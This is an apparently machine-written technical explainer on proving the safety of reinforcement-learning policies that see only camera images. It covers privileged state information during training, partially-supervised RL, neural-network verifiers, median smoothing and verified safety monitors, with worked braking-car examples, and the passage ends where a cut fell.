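# Certifying the safety of reinforcement-learning policies that see only images, using the true state during training

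## States, observations and what a safety certificate says

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that chooses actions, by trial and error. The policy acts in a real or simulated environment and receives a numerical reward at each step, and a training algorithm adjusts it to increase the expected total reward. In robotics and automated driving, the policy is usually a neural network, and in many systems its input is a raw camera image. Such a network can drive well on average and still do something dangerous when the pixels change slightly. A safety certificate is a proof, under stated assumptions, that a given policy avoids situations specified as unsafe, either in every case the proof covers or with a stated probability.

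It is hard even to state what to prove about a camera-based policy, because safety depends on quantities such as position, speed or temperature, which the policy does not receive. Designers can often read these quantities during training, most easily in a simulator, and researchers have used that access in several ways. These methods differ considerably in what they guarantee, and some guarantee nothing.

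### A car that receives only images

Take a car that brakes behind a stopped vehicle and must not come closer than one metre. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, analyse a system very like it. The gap d and the speed v change every tenth of a second according to

d(t+1) = d(t) − 0.1 · v(t)

v(t+1) = max(0, v(t) − 0.1 · (k · u(t) + a₀))

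where u is the brake command, between 0 and 1, k is the strength of the brakes, and a₀ is the deceleration that acts on the car without any braking. A neural network computes u. It receives neither d nor v, only a grey-scale image of 96 by 96 pixels, so 9,216 numbers stand in for two.

The standard model for such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, define it by sets of states, actions and observations, a reward function, a distribution over initial states, a number of steps per episode (the horizon), and two families of probabilities. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Emission probabilities give the chance that the agent receives observation o in state s. The agent never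 receives s itself. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, use a deterministic version in which each state produces exactly one image, o = f(s), each action in a given state has exactly one outcome, s′ = τ(s, a), and the state has far fewer dimensions than the image. In the braking example, s is the pair (d, v), f is the camera, and τ is the pair of equations above.

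An ideal agent would use the whole history of observations to compute a belief state, which is the probability of each state given that history. This computation is rarely feasible with images. Wu and colleagues let the policy depend on the latest image alone, and add that their methods would also work with a short history. Using one image loses information, because a single frame generally shows a gap better than a speed and never shows k. Variables that affect safety but leave no trace in the image cause a separate problem.

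The safety requirement is defined over states. The unsafe set U contains every state with d < 1, and the policy is safe over a horizon T if none of the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T is in U. Wu and colleagues use nearly the same rule in their highway simulations, where a state is unsafe if the car has collided or is within one unit of another vehicle.

To express the same requirement over images, we would need a set containing every array of 9,216 grey values that the camera could record at less than a metre, whether of a white van at noon or a dark lorry in rain, and no array that it could record at two metres. Nobody has an equation for this set, and nobody can derive one from d < 1 because, as Geng and colleagues point out, no interpretable equation maps a physical state to an image. One could train a classifier to recognise "too close", but the definition of safety would then include the classifier's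 mistakes, and anyone who tampered with the pixels could change what counted as safe.

### The true state as privileged information

Privileged information, which here means the true state, is available to the designers during training but not to the deployed policy. Cai and colleagues say it can come from simulators or higher-precision sensors. Wu and colleagues add annotated logs, and call it natural to assume that such information is available during training for any safety-critical application, since developers have to log and annotate the training phase anyway to test and debug.

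A simulator computes each image from the state, so it provides the exact state with almost no extra work, but its images differ from a real camera's. When the state comes from a laser rangefinder on a test car or from an annotated recording, the images are real but the state has measurement error. Treating the recorded state as exact in a proof means assuming that this error is zero.

In Cai and colleagues' formal account, training may use any policy that depends on states, observations and past actions, but the final policy may depend only on observations and past actions. Privileged information can change what the training algorithm finds or what the designers can prove, but not which states the car can tell apart on the road. If two states always produce the same images, the deployed policy cannot react to the difference between them.

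### Four claims that go by the name of safety

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) sorts safety constraints into three levels: those the system is encouraged to meet, those it meets with probability p, and those it is guaranteed to meet. A slightly different division is more useful for reading research results, based on what a paper claims: that violations were rare in tests, that the expected cost is below a limit, that a whole run is safe with a stated probability, or that it is safe in every case covered.

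Test results are the easiest evidence of safety to obtain. *safe-control-gym* (2021), a benchmark suite for robot control, reports the fraction of time that each learned controller spends violating a constraint. This figure describes only the runs that took place. If 300 independent runs start from states drawn from a fixed distribution and none fails, the failure rate under that distribution is below 1 per cent with about 95 per cent confidence. This result gives no useful limit on the failure rate for starting states that are very rare in that distribution, or for disturbances that someone chooses deliberately.

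Much of the safe reinforcement learning literature aims to limit expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the usual form, in which each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and the policy must keep the expected discounted sum of costs over an episode at or below a threshold ξ. Suppose the cost is 1 whenever the car is within a metre of the other vehicle and 0 otherwise, there is no discounting, and ξ = 0.1. A policy that spends ten steps too close in one episode out of a hundred has an expected cost of 0.1, which just meets the limit, and so does a policy that spends one step too close in one episode out of ten. However, the probability of a violation in an episode is 1 per cent for the first policy and 10 per cent for the second.

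There is a link between cost and probability, but it runs in one direction. An episode with any unsafe step has at least one, so on taking expectations

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E(number of unsafe steps).

Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a limit on the probability, which is hard to optimise directly, with a stricter limit on the expected count. The count must be undiscounted, because with a discount factor of 0.9, a violation at step 20 adds only about 0.12 to the sum. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that an expected-cost limit can imply the probabilistic constraint if the cost is chosen suitably, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. They add that the common algorithms for expected-cost problems generally do not guarantee that the limit holds throughout training, so a policy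 may violate a limit that is part of its training objective.

Under a probabilistic guarantee, every state from step 0 to step T lies outside U with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound covers the whole run. A controller that is safe at each step with probability 0.99 is safe over 20 steps with probability of only about 0.82, if failures at different steps are independent. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) raises this objection to an approach that bounds each step separately. The guarantee also holds only for a particular distribution. For Mestres and colleagues, the probability is taken over the random initial state, policy and transitions, so a change in the typical starting gap can invalidate δ.

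Some guarantees themselves hold only with a certain probability, because the designers estimate δ or the cost from finitely many runs. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the constraint violation during training stays below the bias of their estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks as the number of runs grows. They tested a practical version of the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they acknowledge that this version does not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

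A certificate can prove safety in every case it covers, rather than on average. Wu and colleagues require that the car stay out of U up to the horizon for every sequence of disturbances in which no image changes by more than a perturbation budget ε. A single bad sequence makes the claim false, however unlikely it is. But the claim covers only the stated conditions. Wu and colleagues certify horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps from a known starting state, and a 15-step certificate does not rule out a crash at step 16. The proof may also concern a substitute for the real system. Geng and colleagues replace the camera with an image generator, a learned model that produces an image for each state, and they say that their certificates hold for the loop with the generator, not for the real one.

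### Sound and complete verifiers

To prove that a network meets a requirement in every case, engineers use a verifier, a program that takes the network and the requirement and returns "proven", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe case, so one that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. A verifier is complete if it certifies every safe case, which means that it never returns "unknown" (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, *When to Trust AI*, 2023). *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) adds that the answer must arrive in finite time.

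Completeness is often defined with a tolerance. Suppose a method searches for the largest ε under which a policy is still safe. The method is sound if the value it returns is never too high. Wu and colleagues call it γ-complete if that value is too low by at most γ.

Wrong verdicts are much worse than missing ones, and the scoring in the field's annual competition reflects this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. They still call neural network verification an open problem. One difficulty is that many verifiers assume exact real numbers, whereas networks run in floating-point arithmetic, so a counterexample very close to the boundary of a requirement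 can be valid or invalid depending on numerical details of how the network runs.

### Bounding the output of a network

Even a small disturbance allows far more images than a verifier could check one by one. The verifier therefore sets a lower and an upper limit on each input, which together define a box, and computes limits on the output that hold for every point in the box.

A single neuron can illustrate the idea. Suppose it computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.3 and passes the result through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose also that x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Because x₁ has a positive weight and x₂ a negative one, the sum is smallest when x₁ is at its lower limit and x₂ is at its upper limit, which gives 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1. The opposite choice gives the largest value, 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. After the ReLU, the output lies between 0 and 0.9.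 If the requirement is that the output stay below 1, these bounds prove that it is met for every pair of inputs in these ranges.

Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks it as the fastest and loosest of the main bounding methods. It is loose because it treats the neurons in a layer as if they varied independently. In a small network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, two inputs range from −1 to 1, and the first layer computes p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), each of which can reach 2. The next layer computes p + 3q, and intervals give it an upper limit of 8. But p and q cannot both be 2, because p reaches 2 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, which makes q 0. The true maximum is 6. Kwiatkowska and Zhang bound each ReLU by straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which preserves part of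 the dependence between p and q and gives an upper limit of 7.

To close the remaining gap, a verifier has to split cases. A ReLU whose input can have either sign is called unstable. If the verifier treats the two signs separately, the ReLU is linear in each case and adds no error, but k unstable ReLUs can give 2ᵏ cases. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) states that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Sound but incomplete methods scale better but return "unknown" more often.

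Images make all of this worse. If every pixel can change by ε, the input to a neuron connected to the whole image can change by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 9,216 weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 1/255, the input can move by 0.36 in either direction, compared with less than 0.0001 for a neuron with two such weights. If the box is meant to represent what a camera might show, most of the images in it are ones no camera would produce, because real pixels change together, but the verifier still has to cover them. Splitting the box into smaller boxes does not help much either, because halving every dimension of a box over the pixels gives 2 to the power 9,216 pieces, whereas a box over (d, v) gives only 4.

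Geng and colleagues compared the speed and tightness of four verification methods on their braking car. Interval propagation took 0.13 seconds per starting box and left the margin by which the car meets its requirement uncertain by 1.96 on average, in units of distance. A method with linear bounds took 1.85 seconds and reduced the uncertainty to 0.62. The tightest method reached 0.21 and took 149 seconds. With the linear bounds, the image generator and the controller network together caused on average 67 to 78 per cent of the excess width across their four test systems, and the equations of motion caused the rest. These networks are small. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) reports that the perception pipelines of its aircraft-landing and drone-racing systems are well beyond what verification tools can handle, although the motion and the control law can be analysed.

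Designers with access to the true state can get around parts of this difficulty. They can train a perception model to predict the state and let the policy act on the prediction, which is called partially-supervised reinforcement learning. They can also fit an image generator to pairs of states and images, bound the perception error, or train with a critic that receives the state while the policy does not. Finally, they can build a safety filter on states and copy it into one that works from images.

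## Predicting the state first and acting on the prediction

In partially-supervised reinforcement learning, or PSRL, a perception model g predicts the state from the image, and a state-based policy π_s chooses the action from that prediction. Wu and colleagues built their safety certificates on this design in December 2022, and Wu and colleagues presented the work at the IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops in May 2024. The deployed policy is the composition

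π(o) = π_s(g(o)).

This policy needs only the image when it runs, like an end-to-end policy, which is a single network that maps pixels to actions. In the braking car, g would estimate the gap and speed, and π_s would turn them into a brake command. "Supervised" refers to g, which learns from images labelled with the true state, while π_s learns from rewards.

### Training the two networks

Training adjusts g to reduce the squared error ‖g(o) − s‖², averaged over recorded pairs of an image and its true state. For π_s, Wu and colleagues use double deep Q-learning. A network Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and π_s picks the action with the highest estimate. Each recorded step supplies a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, from which the algorithm computes a target:

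y = r + γ · Q′(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a*).

Here γ is the discount factor and Q′ is a separate copy of the network that changes more slowly. The algorithm then adjusts Q to reduce (y − Q(s, a))². It uses two copies because a single network that both picks and values the next action tends to overestimate that action's value. The network picks the action with the highest estimate, and an action is more likely to have the highest estimate if its value is overestimated by chance.

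In their general description, Wu and colleagues update both parts in every iteration. Their highway experiments use a different order:

1. Train the Q-network on true states, which here are the positions of the two nearest vehicles.
2. Let the resulting policy drive, and record each image together with its true state.
3. Train g on these pairs.
4. Join the two networks, so that π_s receives predictions instead of true states.

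The pairs in step 2 should come from the policy's own driving because g is reliable only on images like those it was trained on. A car that brakes at random produces many images of situations that a competent policy never enters, and fitting g to them would make it less accurate on the images the policy does see.

The match is still imperfect because the policy acts on true states in step 2 but on predictions after step 4. The resulting mistakes can take the car to gaps and speeds that are rare in the recordings. A good policy also rarely comes close to another vehicle, so the recordings contain few images from near the unsafe set, where errors matter most. Collecting new pairs with the composed policy while both parts are still learning would reduce the mismatch.

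There is some evidence that the order matters. Lanier, Xu and colleagues, in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up that shares Vorobeychik as an author, train both networks jointly on the loss

L = L_RL + β · L_S,

where L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss, L_S is the prediction loss and β sets the weight of the latter. During training π_s receives predicted states, so it can adapt to the errors g makes, and L_RL adjusts g as well. They compared this with training one network first and then freezing it, on six small control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Training the policy first, which is the order of the highway experiments, was nearly always poor. They attribute this to the fragility of policies that have only ever received true states. Training g first did better. It matched joint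 training on one task and beat it in one configuration of another.

These comparisons measure reward, not safety, and the tasks are much simpler than driving. They also do not undermine the certificates of Wu and colleagues, because a verifier checks the finished networks. A sound certificate holds however the networks were trained, although a poor training order can reduce how much can be certified.

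### A gap misjudged by two metres

Suppose the braking car travels at 10 metres per second and can either coast, which keeps its speed constant, or brake fully, which reduces its speed by 5 metres per second every second. With steps of a tenth of a second, the car covers 10.5 metres while braking to a stop, and each step of coasting covers 1 metre. Since the car must stay at least 1 metre from the stopped vehicle, it can safely coast for another step only if the gap is at least 12.5 metres.

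The true gap is 12 metres, but g predicts 14, with the speed correct. Suppose Q gives braking a value of 5 at either gap. Suppose it gives coasting a value of 6 at 14 metres and −90 at 12 metres, where coasting leads to a heavily penalised violation. π_s receives 14, so it coasts, because 6 is higher than 5.

The true gap is now 11 metres. Even if g makes no further errors and the car brakes at once, it stops half a metre from the other vehicle, inside the unsafe set. If g again overestimates the gap by two metres and predicts 13, the car coasts for one more step, starts braking at a true gap of 10 metres and hits the vehicle at about 2 metres per second.

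At a true gap of 30 metres the same error would do no harm, because the car coasts whether π_s receives 30 or 32. At 14 metres, a prediction of 12 would only make the car brake a little early. The squared error is 4 in all of these cases, so the prediction loss alone does not distinguish a fatal mistake from a harmless one. Averaging also makes rare mistakes harder to detect. If g misjudges the gap by two metres in one image out of 400 and is exact in the rest, its mean squared error is only 0.01. Joint training can help, because L_RL tends to make g more accurate where an error would change the action, but it does not guarantee accuracy on any particular image.

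### What the model assumes

The deterministic model of Wu and colleagues cannot represent a lead driver who may or may not brake unless the state includes whatever determines which happens.

Sensor noise, rain and changing light also violate the assumption of one image per state unless the state includes them. By contrast, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) treats the equations of motion as unknown and models partial observability stochastically to predict the chance that an image-controlled system will remain safe.

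Even if each state produces only one image, several states can produce the same image. PSRL works well only if g can recover the state from what it receives, which Lanier and colleagues call an important limitation. Recovering the state, especially speed, is harder when g receives only the latest image. Suppose the recordings at a certain gap contain identical images, half from cars travelling at 10 metres per second and half from cars at 20. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 15, which is wrong for every car, and π_s then brakes too late for the faster ones. Lanier and colleagues give g a short sequence of images instead of a single one.

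Besides access to the true state, training requires that designers can recognise an unsafe state when the system enters it. A collision signal from the simulator is enough, so they do not have to specify the whole unsafe set in advance. But relying on this signal means the agent can learn from a violation only after committing it, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a road.

### Compared with an end-to-end policy

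When an end-to-end policy fails to brake, it is hard to tell whether the network misread the image or read it correctly and chose the wrong action. With PSRL, an engineer can compare g's output with the recorded state and then feed the true state to π_s. In the example above, π_s brakes when it receives 12 metres, so the error is in g. If π_s had coasted, both g and π_s would have needed correcting.

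An end-to-end network might learn the state in its internal layers anyway. Lanier and colleagues tested this by taking an internal layer with as many numbers as the state and measuring its distance from the true state. On Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task, the mean squared error was 56 for the end-to-end network and 0.20 for PSRL. On another task, Acrobot, it was 16,260 against 0.78. A layer that encoded the state perfectly but in different units or a different order would also score badly, so these figures do not show that the information is missing. But the layer cannot be read directly as a gap or a speed, which is necessary for checking a safety requirement written in those terms.

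Labelled images are also easier to reuse. An image-state pair contains no reward, so it remains valid when the designers change the task, and they only need to retrain π_s on states. This can be much faster than training from images. On Cart Pole, Lanier and colleagues report about 5,500 seconds of training with the true state, 44,000 with PSRL and 85,000 end to end. On a version of Cart Pole with continuous actions, however, PSRL took nearly three times as long as end-to-end training. If the camera changes, the designers can keep π_s and collect new labelled images for g, although π_s may then face errors it has not adapted to.

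Theory also supports using the state in training. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability*, study POMDPs whose hidden states are revealed to the learner afterwards, during training only. They give algorithms that provably learn from a manageable amount of data, even in problems that would otherwise be statistically intractable. Lanier and colleagues object that this work assumes an optimal policy can be computed quickly once the POMDP is known, which is impractical with images. The result therefore explains why state labels are valuable but does not carry over to a neural network trained with PSRL.

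The main drawback of PSRL is that π_s chooses its actions using only the few numbers in the predicted state. If the state contains only the positions of the two nearest vehicles, the policy cannot react to a third, even one clearly visible in the image, whereas an end-to-end policy could learn to. Lanier and colleagues therefore add K extra numbers, computed from the image and trained only through the reward, and call the result PSRL-K. In most of their tasks the extra numbers made little difference. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, plain PSRL did noticeably worse than end-to-end learning, and adding two extra numbers improved it. But the extra numbers have no physical meaning, and as K grows it becomes harder to explain an action using the predicted state.

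A single predicted state also gives no measure of its uncertainty. *VISION-SLS* (2026) criticises methods that separate estimation from control because they rule out actions taken to gain information, which robots often need when something blocks the view. This criticism applies especially to the training order of the highway experiments. Training a Q-network on true states does not reward it for getting a better view, because it already has all the information that view could provide. A car with such a policy would not slow down or move sideways to see past a parked van unless the manoeuvre increased its reward for some other reason. *VISION-SLS* also accepts that end-to-end policies scale to complex visual tasks but are difficult to certify.

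### A verified check around an end-to-end policy

A designer can also extract the state only to check safety and let an end-to-end policy choose the actions. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) proposed this design two years before PSRL. The policy proposes an action from the whole image. An object detector extracts the positions of the objects that matter for safety, and a monitor uses them to check whether the proposed action is safe. If it is not, the system replaces it with a random choice among the safe actions.

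Hunt and colleagues train the detector on images they make by pasting one picture of each object onto a single background at random positions and angles. They therefore know the correct positions without using the simulator's internal state. The monitor comes from a model of the motion and a general description of safe control, which a theorem prover shows to be safe before learning begins.

For a car approaching a fixed obstacle, the monitor permits an acceleration a only if

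2B(d − m) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv),

where d is the detected gap, v the speed, B the maximum braking, T the longest time until the next decision, and m a margin for perception error. Dividing both sides by 2B makes the condition easier to read: the gap, less the margin, must exceed the distance covered during T plus the distance needed to brake to a stop afterwards. With B = 5, v = 10, T = 0.1 and a = 0, that distance is 11 metres. (Hunt and colleagues treat motion as continuous, which makes the braking distance 10 metres instead of 10.5.) Add the one metre the car must keep free and a margin of two metres, and the monitor permits coasting only if the detected gap is above 14. At a true gap of 12 metres, a detector that is off by at most two metres reports no more than 14, so the monitor blocks the action that caused the crash in the PSRL example. A three-metre error could get through.

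Hunt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, every state in a run is safe, both during and after training. They assume that the detector's error in each object's position never exceeds a known bound. They also assume that the run starts safe and that at least one safe action remains available after any sequence of safe actions. Finally, they assume that the model of the motion covers everything the environment can do, and that the description of the controller covers every action the system takes. The theorem itself applies only to the detected positions. Extending it to the real positions requires the error bound and a sufficient margin in the safety requirement.

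The error bound is a strong assumption because it must hold for every image the system encounters, though they call these assumptions mild. They do not prove the bound for their detector. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists methods for verifying computer vision among what the field still needs.

The experiments compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, with and without the check in four simple simulated environments. The figures are medians over at least four runs.

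| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO alone | Unsafe actions, with check | Final reward, PPO alone | Final reward, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting X's and avoiding O's | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes, and the agent earns reward for removing them, so the reward encourages unsafe behaviour. The check prevented this behaviour without changing the reward. An appendix to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* explains why the replacement action is random. If the system always substituted the same safe action, the agent could not distinguish the blocked action from its substitute and would have no reason to stop proposing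 the blocked one. A random substitute makes the outcome less predictable, so the agent will probably learn to avoid unsafe proposals.

Because the policy still receives the whole image, the detector needs to find only what matters for safety. In the first environment, it locates the agent and the O's, while the policy learns from pixels where the X's are. In PSRL, by contrast, the state has to contain whatever the policy needs to act well, unless extra learned numbers supplement it. However, Hunt and colleagues need a trustworthy model of the motion (the monitor) while the system runs, and a safe fallback action at every step. PSRL has no monitor to intervene when g outputs 14 metres instead of 12, so a proof of safety has to cover every action that π_s might choose in response to g's errors.

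## Which actions a disturbed image can cause

An adversary who alters the image can push g's prediction further from the truth. Wu and colleagues account for this with a procedure that takes an image o and a perturbation budget ε and returns a set of actions, A_ε(o). The adversary may replace o with any image o + δ with δ within the budget, and the set must contain every action the policy would choose for any of those images. If the set contains only "brake", no permitted change to that image can stop the car from braking.

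The procedure first finds how far the adversary can shift the predicted state. It then finds which actions π_s could choose for predictions in that range. The method for the first step depends on how the budget measures δ.

A per-pixel budget (the ℓ∞ norm) lets the adversary change every pixel by up to ε at once. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so ε = 1/255 allows a change of one grey level per pixel. A Euclidean budget (the ℓ2 norm) limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to ε, so the adversary can change one pixel a lot or many pixels slightly. In the braking car's image of 96 by 96 pixels, a change of one grey level everywhere has a Euclidean length of 96/255, or about 0.38. A Euclidean budget of 0.38 therefore allows every image that the per-pixel budget of 1/255 allows, and also images in which a single pixel changes by 0.38.

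Wu and colleagues use a verifier called α,β-CROWN for per-pixel budgets and a technique called median smoothing for Euclidean ones.

### Bounding the prediction with straight lines

α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron by linear functions of the previous layer, rather than by fixed limits as interval propagation does. It substitutes these functions into one another, from the output back to the pixels. This gives two linear functions of the pixels, one never below the network's output for any image in the budget and the other never above it. Their extreme values are as easy to find as those of a single neuron's weighted sum.

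When a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the line u(z − l)/(u − l) joins the two ends of its graph and is an upper bound. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The program can therefore search for the values of α that make the final bound tightest, and the "α" in the name refers to this search.

If the best bound is still too loose, the verifier splits unstable ReLUs into cases, a strategy called branch and bound. Each case adds a constraint such as z ≤ 0. Earlier verifiers commonly passed these constraints to a linear-programming solver, which is slow. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) builds them into the bound.

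For example, suppose the verifier needs an upper limit on 2x₁ + x₂, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. If it ignores the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, it gets 3. The verifier can instead subtract β(x₁ + x₂) from the function, for some β ≥ 0. Because x₁ + x₂ is never positive under the constraint, the subtraction never makes the function smaller, so the new function's maximum over the whole box is still a valid upper limit. With β = 1, the new function is x₁, whose maximum of 1 is also the true maximum under the constraint. The verifier tunes β in the same way as α. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound with this technique ran up to a thousand times faster than versions that solve linear programs. If branch and bound stops early, its bounds are still sound, only looser.

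Applied to g, the verifier returns a lower and an upper limit for every coordinate of the predicted state.

### Taking the median of noisy predictions

Median smoothing treats the network as a black box. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) developed it for object detectors. Applied to g, it makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and runs g on all of them. For each coordinate of the state, the policy then uses the median of these predictions instead of g(o).

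If the adversary shifts the image by δ, the noisy copies come from a slightly shifted cloud of images. When δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of predictions below any given value can change only by a limited amount. Chiang and colleagues work out that amount. For every δ shorter than ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the predictions for the undisturbed image:

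lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If ε is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Nobody has to search through possible disturbances, because the noisy copies of one image provide both limits.

Suppose the noisy predictions of a gap follow a bell curve around 12 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If ε is half of σ, the median stays between 11.5 and 12.5 metres. The bound on the mean is much looser. A few extreme predictions can move the mean a long way, so its bound depends on the full range of g's outputs. If that range is 0 to 100 metres, Chiang and colleagues' formula guarantees only that the mean stays between 4.7 and 25 metres.

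The method works with networks of any size. Chiang and colleagues applied it to three standard object detectors without retraining them. They placed a denoiser in front of each detector because the limits are tighter when the predictions for the noisy images agree.

The designers can only estimate the percentiles from a sample. With 1,000 noisy copies, the 69th percentile is near the 692nd smallest prediction, but to be 99.9 per cent confident that the limit is high enough, they have to take roughly the 740th. A state with four coordinates needs eight such limits, and the probability that at least one is wrong could be up to 0.8 per cent. A proof that relies on a hundred images would need much higher confidence in the limits for each image. The guarantee also applies to the median of g's predictions, not to g itself. The car therefore has to run g on many noisy copies at every time step,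 and even then it has only an estimate of the median.

### From predicted states to actions

Both methods give an interval for each coordinate of the predicted state. Wu and colleagues enclose these intervals in a box that extends the same distance γ from the prediction in every coordinate, choosing the smallest γ that works. They then apply α,β-CROWN to the Q-network and obtain, for each action a, a lower limit L(a) and an upper limit H(a) on Q(s, a) over all states s in the box. An action stays in A_ε(o) if its upper limit reaches the highest lower limit:

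H(a) ≥ the largest L(b) over all actions b.

Discarding the other actions is safe. If H(a) is below L(b) for some b, then Q(s, a) ≤ H(a) < L(b) ≤ Q(s, b) for every state in the box. Action b has a higher value than a in all these states, so π_s never chooses a there.

This second step is usually much easier for a verifier than the first because the Q-network has so few inputs. In the 2026 verification competition, for example, one set of questions concerned small networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers answered all 186 questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

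### A policy small enough to check by hand

Suppose an image has four pixels, the state is a single number s that grows with the gap to the next car, and

g(o) = 0.5·o₁ − 0.5·o₂ + 1·o₃ + 0·o₄ + 1.

For the image (0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.5), g predicts s = 2. Let the policy choose between two actions with the values

Q_keep = s − 1.5 and Q_brake = 0.5·s − 0.8.

At s = 2 these are 0.5 and 0.2, so the car keeps its speed. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the prediction changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 2, so γ = 2ε.

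| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Predicted state | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Q_keep | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Q_brake | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| Actions in the set | keep | keep, brake |

At ε = 0.05, the highest value of braking (0.25) is below the lowest value of keeping speed (0.4), so the test retains only "keep". At ε = 0.15, the intervals overlap, so the test also retains "brake".

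Yet the adversary cannot make this car brake with a budget of 0.15. The test compares the highest value of braking with the lowest value of keeping speed, although these occur in different states. Braking reaches 0.35 only at s = 2.3, where keeping speed is worth 0.8, and keeping speed falls to 0.2 only at s = 1.7, where braking is worth 0.05. The difference Q_keep − Q_brake is 0.5·s − 0.7, which is positive whenever s is above 1.4. The adversary needs a budget of 0.3 to push the prediction down to 1.4, but the test retains "brake" from 0.1 upwards. A verifier that bounded the difference directly would correctly rule out braking at a budget of 0.15.

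The test is therefore sound but not complete. Wu and colleagues call the procedure sound if the adversary cannot induce any action outside the set. Completeness must mean the converse, that the adversary can induce every action in the set. Their printed formula for completeness only restates soundness, but their proof relies on the converse. An extra action in the set, such as "brake", never leads to a false certificate, but it makes the later search over possible futures include one that cannot happen. If that future contains a collision, the method fails to certify a safe policy.

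### What the true state contributes

This calculation uses only the image, the budget and the two trained networks, not the true state. Designers used true states to train g, but the bound is valid even if they trained it badly.

In the earlier example, the car's true gap is 12 metres, g predicts 14, and the car coasts whenever the predicted gap is at least 12.5. If an adversary can shift the prediction by up to 0.3 metres, every prediction lies between 13.7 and 14.3, so the set of possible actions contains only "coast". The set is correct, because the car will coast whatever the adversary does, but the car will end up too close to the other vehicle. The bound shows which actions the policy can take, and someone still has to check their consequences from the true state.

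The bound also applies to policies that are a single network. An end-to-end Q-network assigns a value to each action directly from the pixels, so a verifier can bound those values over all permitted images and apply the same test. RADIAL, one of the training methods that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, already treats g and Q as a single network and trains it with interval bounds on its action values.

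Analysing g and Q separately can make the result less precise. Suppose a disturbance moves the predicted positions of two vehicles forward by a metre each. The distance between them stays the same, but the box also includes states where one vehicle has moved forward and the other back, which changes the distance by two metres. A policy that decides whether to merge between them might then appear to have more possible actions than it really does. Using one γ for every coordinate makes this worse, because the coordinate that moves most sets the range for all the others. A verifier that analyses g and Q together can avoid both problems, but it has to analyse the larger combined network.

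As before, the main benefit for designers is that they can tell which part is at fault. The size of γ, which is in metres if g predicts distances, helps them do this. If a dangerous action appears in the set when γ is 20 centimetres, the Q-network is too sensitive. If γ is 15 metres, the problem is either the perception model or the verifier's bounds on it, which may be too loose. Nothing suggests that predicting the state makes a policy robust by itself. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, PSRL without adversarial training produced no meaningful safety certificates.

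### Changes that a pixel budget does not describe

A pixel budget is a reasonable model of tampering with the signal between the camera and the network, or of sensor noise with a known maximum, but it doesn't model most things that go wrong on a road well.

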